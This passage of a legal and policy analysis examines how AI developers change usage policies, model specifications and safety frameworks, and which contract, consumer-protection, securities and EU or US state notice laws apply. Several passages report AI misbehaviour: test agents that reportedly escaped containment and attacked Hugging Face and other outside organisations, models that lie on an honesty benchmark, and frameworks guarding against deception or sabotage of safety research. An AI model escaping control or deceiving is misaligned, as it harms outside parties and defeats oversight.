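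She has no contract with the developer, but American law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court set three conditions. The outsider must stand to benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and allowing the outsider to sue must fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. The woman could meet the first condition, and the developer may have written the ban to protect people like her. But the broker bought access to a model and probably did not intend to give her legal rights. Commercial contracts also often expressly deny rights to third parties.

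The ban was also a promise by customers to the developer. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar arrangement in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), in which workers at foreign factories sued the retailer over the labour standards in its contracts with suppliers. The court held that Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised the workers that it would. Developers likewise reserve the right to enforce their usage policies. At best, the woman could have sued the broker for breaking its promise while the ban was in force.

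Once the developer removed the ban, that promise no longer existed. The parties to a contract can generally change a term that benefits an outsider until the outsider justifiably relies on it, sues to enforce it or accepts it at a party's request. Someone who has never heard of the usage policy has done none of these things.

Promissory estoppel is another possible argument. It can make a promise enforceable without a contract if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it, and enforcement is needed to avoid injustice. The woman did not rely on the ban, because she didn't know about it. A better claimant would be a women's shelter that read the policy and decided not to buy protection against AI-assisted tracking. But a developer that openly reserves the right to change its policy could argue that nobody should have relied on it staying the same.

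A direct assurance would give the shelter a stronger case. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee told her by phone that the company would take care of them. The Ninth Circuit allowed her to pursue a claim based on that promise, but said that "a general monitoring policy" would not be enough. If the developer had told the shelter in writing that it would keep the ban for two years, the shelter might recover what it lost by relying on that assurance. It would be much less likely to get a court to order the developer to restore the ban for everyone.

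A customer who wanted to keep the ban would be only slightly better placed, because the ban in their contract limits what they themselves may do. Removing it does not break the contract unless the developer also promised to impose the same limit on everyone else. Contract law therefore protects somewhat against unexpected restrictions but very little against relaxations. The woman would have to rely on privacy or harassment law against the broker, or on a regulator.

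### Why a model specification is rarely a promise

A developer's customers usually have no contractual right to the behaviour that its model specification describes. A court will enforce a statement as a contractual promise only if the statement is reasonably definite and part of the agreement. Specifications tend to satisfy neither condition. OpenAI and Anthropic both present theirs as aims that their models may not meet, and OpenAI's Terms of Use don't include the Model Spec. Those terms require users, but not OpenAI, to follow OpenAI's other policies.

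*Rodman* shows how a company can exclude other statements from a contract. Safeway's terms were the "sole" terms of the agreement, and other statements on its website were for customers' convenience. In June 2011, Safeway updated an FAQ on the site to disclose the price difference, and it later argued that customers could not claim for purchases made after that. The court rejected the argument because, under Safeway's own clause, changes elsewhere on the site could not alter the contract. A similar clause would normally prevent a customer from suing over a sentence in a model specification.

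Consumer terms may also contradict such a claim. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six AI services guaranteed performance, stability or accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties. A user who complained that ChatGPT was more flattering than the Model Spec allows would probably lose for that reason alone.

A specification could still affect a contract dispute. The *Rodman* court considered evidence from outside the contract to interpret an ambiguous word, and a court could use a specification in the same way. If a contract promised a "neutral" assistant, the developer's published account of neutrality might help define that word. A large customer could also negotiate a clause making a dated version of the specification binding. A few commitments are definite enough to enforce if a contract included them, such as OpenAI's commitment not to use system messages to deliberately compromise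 its model's objectivity.

Without such a clause, laws on misleading statements may be more useful. The customers in *Zappos* had based their contract claims on assurances elsewhere on the website. The same court later dismissed most of their common-law claims, a category that includes breach of contract, but allowed most of their statutory claims to continue (*In re Zappos.com, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

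## Deception law and statutory duties to give notice

Laws against deception cover a company's public statements, even those that aren't part of a contract. In the 1990s Nike answered reports of abuses at its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising, alleging that some of these statements were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let the case proceed. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The US Constitution protects commercial speech less strongly than political speech. Nike settled the next year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

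Someone could bring a similar case over an AI developer's account of how its models behave or what it forbids customers to do. California voters have since limited private suits under these laws to people who lost money or property, so most outsiders depend on public officials to act.

### The federal test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and individuals cannot sue under it. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

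Unfairness is a separate test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

The table applies the deception test to some invented cases.

| What the developer does | Strength of a deception claim |
|---|---|
| Promises 30 days' notice of changes and gives three | Strong, because it broke an express promise about its own conduct |
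| States that it never uses hidden instructions to slant answers, and does so | Strong, for the same reason |
| Announces that an update "only clarifies" its policy, when the update also drops a ban | Moderate, and dependent on whether the ban affected customers' decisions |
| States that it aims for a neutral model, which sometimes gives slanted answers | Weak, because a reasonable reader would not expect perfection |
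| Deletes a ban and never mentions it again | Weak, unless it had implied that the ban was permanent |

Deception law therefore gives a developer a reason to describe its changes accurately, but a weaker reason to describe them at all.

Deception law also offers little to the woman in the earlier example. A data broker tracked her after a developer openly lifted its ban on tracking, so the developer had deceived nobody. An unfairness claim might reach further, because the injured person does not have to be a customer. In 2021 the FTC barred SpyFone, which sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from the surveillance business, partly because of the harm to the people who were monitored. But a developer that merely stopped forbidding one use of a general model would be much further removed from the harm than SpyFone was.

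### Changing a promise retroactively

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products, used its website to collect parents' names, addresses and purchase histories, and their children's ages and genders. It promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or loan this information. In June 2003 it posted a new policy that allowed sharing, and applied that policy to data it had already collected. The FTC (2004) alleged that this retroactive change was likely to cause substantial injury, for example by exposing people to unwanted direct mail. The case was the FTC's first over a material change to a privacy policy.

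Gateway settled and gave up the $4,600 it had earned from renting the data. The final order from the FTC (2004) barred Gateway from sharing anything it had collected before June 20, 2003 unless the person gave "express affirmative" consent. That is a higher standard than the contract cases set. Tile could bind its users to new terms with an email that went to spam, but under this order an unanswered email would not have let Gateway share old data. Because Gateway settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

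The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a post on its technology blog, applied the same reasoning to AI. The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025) reprints the post's argument that a developer's users may be its most accessible source of new data, even though it has promised to protect their information. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the post's central warning that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on consumers' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

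It is unclear whether the FTC still endorses the post. The agency's search site lists it, but Wired reported in 2025 that the FTC had taken down several other posts on AI from the same period. A blog post has no legal force of its own, so even if the FTC withdrew this one, Section 5 would be unchanged and the agency could still bring another case like Gateway's.

Anthropic avoided much of this problem in 2025, when it began using consumers' chats for training. It asked existing users to choose whether to allow this, and applied the new terms only to chats they started or resumed afterwards. But the switch in its notice was on by default, a weaker form of consent than the Gateway order required.

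The case is less helpful for challenging a changed usage policy. Gateway had already collected the data when it broke its promise, and parents could not take the data back, whereas a customer who dislikes a new usage policy can usually leave. The closest parallel is a customer who paid for a year because the developer advertised a particular restriction, then found that the developer had dropped it.

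### The FTC's 2026 investigation

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not previously been public. The agency has confirmed the investigation. In mid-October it also confirmed that it had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

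The contents of the subpoenas are less certain, because *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) relied on one person familiar with the investigation. That person said each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The person also said the FTC would later send demands to other AI organisations.

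If that account is right, the FTC is collecting the evidence it would need to compare the companies' promises with their conduct. But it has not accused either company of deception or confirmed any interest in unannounced policy changes. It is well suited to investigating such changes because it can demand internal records that show when a company's staff began to apply a rule differently. The public might never see those records, because the FTC generally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

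### What shareholders can claim

Anthropic now also has to consider investors, because it sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a materially misleading statement in the registration statement, the disclosure document a company files before such a sale. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. An investor who paid $83 and sold at $70 before suing could claim up to $13 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proved was not caused by the misleading statement.

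For statements elsewhere, including blog posts and policy pages, investors mainly use the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company misled the market knowingly or recklessly about something material, and that this caused their loss. Silence is rarely enough. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the part of the rule on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Shareholders would probably have no claim under that part if Anthropic dropped a ban from its usage policy and said nothing, but they might if it kept describing the ban in its quarterly reports.

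Companies often defend such statements as aspirational. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017 because a code of ethics describes how a company wants its staff to behave and does not imply that they always do. Anthropic could make a similar argument about its constitution, which warns that Claude may not live up to it.

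The defence does not protect false statements of fact. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over those reports but rejected claims over vaguer statements about the company's commitment to privacy. Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million. By the same distinction, "we want Claude to be honest" is probably safe, but "we tested this model under our published framework" is not if no such test took place.

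Shareholders can recover only their own losses. If a developer quietly relaxes a rule and sales rise, its share price may rise too. Investors would then have no losses to recover, even if the change endangers other people.

Securities rules contain one useful model for reporting changes. A listed company must disclose an amendment to its code of ethics for top executives within four business days, unless the amendment is purely technical. It must also disclose any waiver of the code it grants them, including an implicit waiver, which occurs when the company learns of a material breach and does not act within a reasonable time. The rule covers private exceptions and some failures to enforce, which a diff cannot detect. No securities rule requires the same disclosures for a usage policy.

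### Europe's two notice rules

The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 protects businesses that sell to consumers through marketplaces, app stores and similar services. Article 3 requires the platform to notify these businesses of a proposed change to its terms at least 15 days before the change takes effect. The period must be longer if they need more time to adapt, for example by rewriting software. Businesses may end the contract before the period expires, and a change that breaks the notice rule is void. The platform may act faster to comply with a legal duty or to counter an imminent danger such as fraud or malware. Edits that do not alter the meaning of the terms do not count as changes.

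The regulation probably does not cover a firm that buys access to a model and builds its own product, because the developer does not connect that firm with consumers. It could cover an app store or shopping service inside a chatbot.

The 15-day rule is still in force, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have kept a few articles until the end of 2032, but not Article 3. Several member states wanted to keep more of the regulation, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) sets out a compromise from April under which Article 3 would stay indefinitely. By June the draft also included a review of the remaining articles every three years, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

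Göhsl (2026) points out that full repeal would be difficult in practice because the EU's Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation for some of its definitions. In October, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had agreed on a position and would enter negotiations with the European Parliament. Until those negotiations end, businesses cannot be sure that the rule will remain.

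Article 14 of the Digital Services Act applies more widely, but its notice duty is vaguer. A provider must explain in its terms any restrictions on the information that users supply, and must inform users of any significant change to those terms, but the article sets no minimum notice period. It also requires the provider to apply and enforce its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. That could help a user if a provider suspends their account under a new and arbitrary reading of an unchanged rule.

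The Act applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information that other people provide. Social networks clearly qualify, so X has to follow Article 14 when it restricts what users post, including posts they make with Grok. The Act also covers search engines, including the AI features built into them. A standalone chatbot is harder to classify because the model writes the answers itself. Some of its features may still qualify, such as a public gallery of custom chatbots, pages on which users share conversations, or a search function.

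OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the 45 million at which the Commission can impose the Digital Services Act's strictest duties on a platform or search engine. Plain access to a model through an API probably falls outside the Act. Article 14 may therefore apply to a usage policy for some features of a product but not for others.

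### California's reporting law and New York's

California tried to create a public record of changes to social media terms. Assembly Bill 587, which became law in 2022, applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Twice a year, each company had to send the state's attorney general its current terms of service and a complete description of any changes since its last report. The attorney general would then publish the reports.

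The law also required each company to report whether its terms defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to supply any definitions. Companies had to describe their policies on each category and give figures on the posts they had flagged. A company that failed to comply risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X sued in 2023, and a federal trial court declined to block the law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the requirements about the listed categories probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without them. California settled in February 2025, accepting that those requirements were unconstitutional and agreeing to pay about $346,000 of X's legal fees.

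The duties to file the current terms and describe changes survived, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar record of AI developers' policies, but this is not a ruling that such duties are constitutional. X's appeal concentrated on the categories, so the Ninth Circuit never examined the record of changes separately.

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act took effect in June 2025 with very similar requirements. X sued again, calling the law a "carbon copy" of California's (Fortune, 2025). The law's two sponsors replied that X was using the First Amendment to avoid accountability. The trial judge, John Cronan, dismissed the suit on August 26, 2026, rejecting the argument that the law unconstitutionally forced X to disclose "highly sensitive and controversial speech" (Stempel, 2026). New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so Cronan did not have to follow the California decision.

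A separate New York law requires social networks to have a policy on hateful conduct, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm, reports that the law professor Eugene Volokh and others sued shortly before the law took effect, and that a federal trial court then blocked it. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026), New York's highest court interpreted the law more narrowly in June 2026, concluding that networks do not have to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct, which makes the law easier to defend. The federal appeals court for New York must still decide the case in light of that reading.

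### Which duties could survive a First Amendment challenge

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, a test that few laws pass. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

The Supreme Court created an easier test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement. The advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

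The trial judge in X's California case applied this easier test. The Ninth Circuit held that the test did not apply, because the reports were not advertising and made each company give its opinion on disputed questions, such as what counts as hate speech. The court accepted California's stated aim of transparency but found that the law went further than necessary. The state could, for example, have asked whether a company moderated a category of speech without making it define the category.

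Litigation over a 2021 Florida law gives the most direct evidence on whether a law can require notice of policy changes. The law required large social media platforms to publish their standards and inform users of changes before making them. It also prohibited them from changing their rules more than once every 30 days and required a detailed explanation each time they removed a post. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, found that the duties to publish standards and announce changes were probably constitutional under *Zauderer*. It found that the 30-day limit and the duty to explain removals probably were not. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because the lower courts had not considered the full range of the law's applications. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning is therefore persuasive but no longer binding.

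The table applies these decisions to duties that a legislature might impose on AI developers.

| Duty | Prospects in court |
|---|---|
| Keep every dated version of a policy public | Good, since the developer has already published the text |
| Notify users before a change takes effect | Good, since the Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar duty |
| List the wording added and removed | Good, if small corrections are exempt |
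| State whether each change makes a rule stricter or looser | Uncertain, since the answer can require judgement |
| Define "disinformation" or "political bias" and explain the policy on it | Poor in the Ninth Circuit, better after the New York ruling |

A duty to keep a neutral record of versions is the safest of these duties because it does not require the developer to express any new opinion. Such a record would also have been enough to expose OpenAI's deletion of its military ban, but it leaves outsiders to interpret the changes.

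Requiring developers to explain their policies would give outsiders more information but carry more legal risk. The risk is highest for model specifications, which cover subjects such as political neutrality and how a model should discuss contested facts. A company could argue, as X did, that the state was forcing it to take a public position. That argument would be weaker if the law required the company to explain a ban on tenant screening or weapons development, because such a ban is mainly a condition on how customers may use a product they pay for.

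The Eleventh Circuit objected to Florida's 30-day limit because it restricted how platforms exercised editorial judgement over other people's posts. A developer might make the same objection to a minimum notice period for changes to its model specification. It would have more difficulty objecting to a notice period that applied only to changes in customers' contractual rights, which legislatures have long regulated. A legislature could cover model specifications and contractual terms in separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

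## Laws on published safety frameworks and how developers responded

Lawmakers have regulated changes to safety frameworks more closely than changes to any other document that sets out an AI developer's rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain important changes to it. The current New York rules come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. Developers that sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act make similar commitments.

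| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Changes covered | "Material modification" | "Material modification" | Any update |
| What the developer must provide | The new text and a justification | The new text and a justification | The new text and a changelog with reasons, version number and date |
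| Recipient | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after internal approval |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

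### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and when it updates the framework. The subjects concern only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so how much it requires of a developer depends largely on what the developer promises in its framework.

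The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". The developer is therefore the first to judge whether a change is material.

The developer has 30 days after a change to publish it, so the public may get no advance notice. A developer could loosen a threshold on May 1, release a model under the new rule on May 10, and publish the new text with its reasons on May 31. Until then, the public would be relying on a rule that the company had dropped. It is unclear whether the May 10 release would violate the duty to follow the published framework. The developer also does not have to keep the old version online or mark what it changed, so outsiders would still need a saved copy to compare with the new text.

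Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A developer may face penalties if it fails to publish a required document, fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

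Without auditors, the attorney general may depend on a company's own staff for evidence. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Such a report could reveal that a company had quietly reinterpreted a rule. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so it may not cover some private exceptions.

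California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, after AI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. However, the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes prohibit, so citing it does not rule out an argument based on SB 53.

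### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking SB 53. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act also leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The state cannot enforce the act until it takes effect in January.

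New York may still prove stricter in practice. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, so a vague framework could satisfy California's requirement but not New York's. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make further rules on reporting and publication. The office could require a public changelog without new legislation.

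### The EU Code of Practice

Developers sign the Code voluntarily. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign still have to comply with the AI Act by other means.

Signatories must record every update to their frameworks, so they can't omit a change by deciding that it is immaterial. They must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and identify any instances where they did not.

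Signatories must disclose much less to the public than to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary of their framework and updates, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office therefore gets a better record of changes than California requires, but the public may never see it.

The AI Office can demand documents, test models and, in serious cases, request a model's withdrawal from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times the maximum California can seek for one violation. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice.

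*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models attacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions about how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

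### Coverage of usage policies and model specifications

The 30-day rule in the two state laws applies only to safety frameworks. The laws cover usage policies separately, by requiring a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a transparency report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". This should produce a dated record of the main restrictions at each release. But the developer can edit its usage policy between releases without publishing a new report, and the report need not include an exception for one customer, because that is not generally applicable. Even if these laws had existed in January 2024, OpenAI could have deleted its military ban without reporting it, unless it released a model at the same time.

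The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep documentation for each model, including its acceptable-use policy. Signatories to the Code's transparency chapter must update this documentation and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. Businesses that build on the model can request the parts intended for them and should normally receive them within 14 days. Developers should therefore still have their old policies, but the public has no right to see them.

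Unlike either state law, the Code covers model specifications as such. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that explains how it intends the model to behave. The report must include the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse to handle, and the system prompt.

For their most capable models, signatories must normally update this report every six months if the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed, and include a changelog. They must update it sooner if a change seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can thus see unpublished system prompts. But a change that only made a model more flattering would probably not require an early update, and a developer could edit a system prompt many times in six months.

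### How companies applied their own rules

Much of what outsiders know about compliance comes from Gallagher's article for The Midas Project, the watchdog group that runs Watchtower. The main issue in the article's accounts of OpenAI, xAI and Google is how each company interpreted its own rule.

#### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

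The framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Its safety report, as quoted by Fortune, had said that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged having no robust way to measure such autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

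OpenAI disclosed its interpretation only in the report on the model concerned. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification if the interpretation changed the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework already meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous term in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a developer may benefit from its own unclear drafting.

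#### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually precise rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9% and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

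SB 53 was not yet law, but a similar release today could violate it unless the framework exempted coding models. A numerical threshold makes a breach much easier to recognise, but a company can still dispute which models the threshold covers.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the threshold makes sense only if it is the rate of lying. If the test had used 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points, so the result would not have shown with confidence that the true rate was below 50%.

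#### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

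Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

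The evidence that Google had substituted another model is circumstantial, because a model can also score much higher when it has more time to reason. But an increase of 53 points looks like a "material increase in performance" either way, and outsiders could not check evaluations that Google had not published. The model's identity also matters under SB 53, which requires a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

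### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to commit the company to either adopt specific safeguards when a model reached a given level of capability or pause. Gallagher considers this the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, the new document was much thinner and defined tiers of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards. The RSP continued as a voluntary policy.

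In February 2026, version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the core commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The legal separation between the RSP and the document Anthropic designates for compliance is less secure than Gallagher suggests. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The RSP appears to fit that definition even if Anthropic designates another document. If a court agreed, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to follow the RSP and publish a justification for version 3.0. If not, Anthropic could revise the RSP's more detailed promises without meeting the 30-day rule. Either way, SB 53 would prohibit materially misleading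 statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

Requiring an explanation for the revision would not have prevented it. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a developer for failing to publish a justification, but the law does not require anyone to find the justification convincing.

### Karnofsky's argument about binding thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, defended the decision to drop its binding commitments. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". His argument is about the incentive, since he does not believe that Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements.

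A simple calculation shows why fines may not remove that incentive. Suppose an honest finding would force a pause that costs the company C. A false finding carries a fine of F, and q is the chance that a regulator proves it was false. The fine outweighs the gain from a false finding only if

q × F > C.

If the pause would cost $500 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million could not outweigh it even if detection were certain. The $600 million European fine in the earlier example would outweigh it only if the chance of detection exceeded 83%. Lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation would add to the cost of a false finding. But Karnofsky's concern applies even if no one lies, because evaluators with ambiguous results may give their employer the benefit of the doubt.

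Critics accept much of this diagnosis but reject the remedy. Gallagher argues that the RSP failed because it applied only to Anthropic. If every developer had to stop at the same threshold, a company that honestly reported reaching it would be at less of a disadvantage. Adler argues that companies should not evaluate themselves. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

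The critics have the better answer to the problem of biased judgement. Dropping the pause commitment gives a developer one less reason to misjudge a model, but it also means that correctly finding a model to be over the threshold no longer requires a pause, which was the main consequence. Using an independent evaluator would keep that requirement, and the evaluator would have less to lose from an honest result. The developer could still try to influence the evaluator, or change the threshold before the evaluation.

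Deciding who should write common thresholds is harder. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher proposes following the model of US financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit.

### Does legal force lead companies to promise less?

Anthropic's compliance framework is the best evidence that developers promise less when their promises are enforceable. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy, but when California made such promises enforceable, the company wrote a less demanding document to satisfy the law.

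The other cases provide less support. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the company's own threshold, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. Hermle and Leicht based their prediction on commercial pressure, not legal liability. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the policy it treated as voluntary, and Kaplan blamed competition. The law may still have contributed if Anthropic feared that a court would treat the RSP as its legal framework.

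The fine is also too small to explain much. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Anthropic may have worried more about the publicity and further lawsuits that could follow an official finding that it had broken its own rules.

Legal force also has benefits, since it let The Midas Project accuse OpenAI of breaking the law rather than just a voluntary promise. The evidence suggests that a law can lead a company to keep its firmest promises out of the document that a state can enforce, but it does not show that the law makes companies promise less overall. New York's requirement for detail will be a useful test from January 2027. If companies respond with longer descriptions but no firmer commitments, detailed disclosure rules will have done little to solve the problem.

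### Auditors under the White House accord

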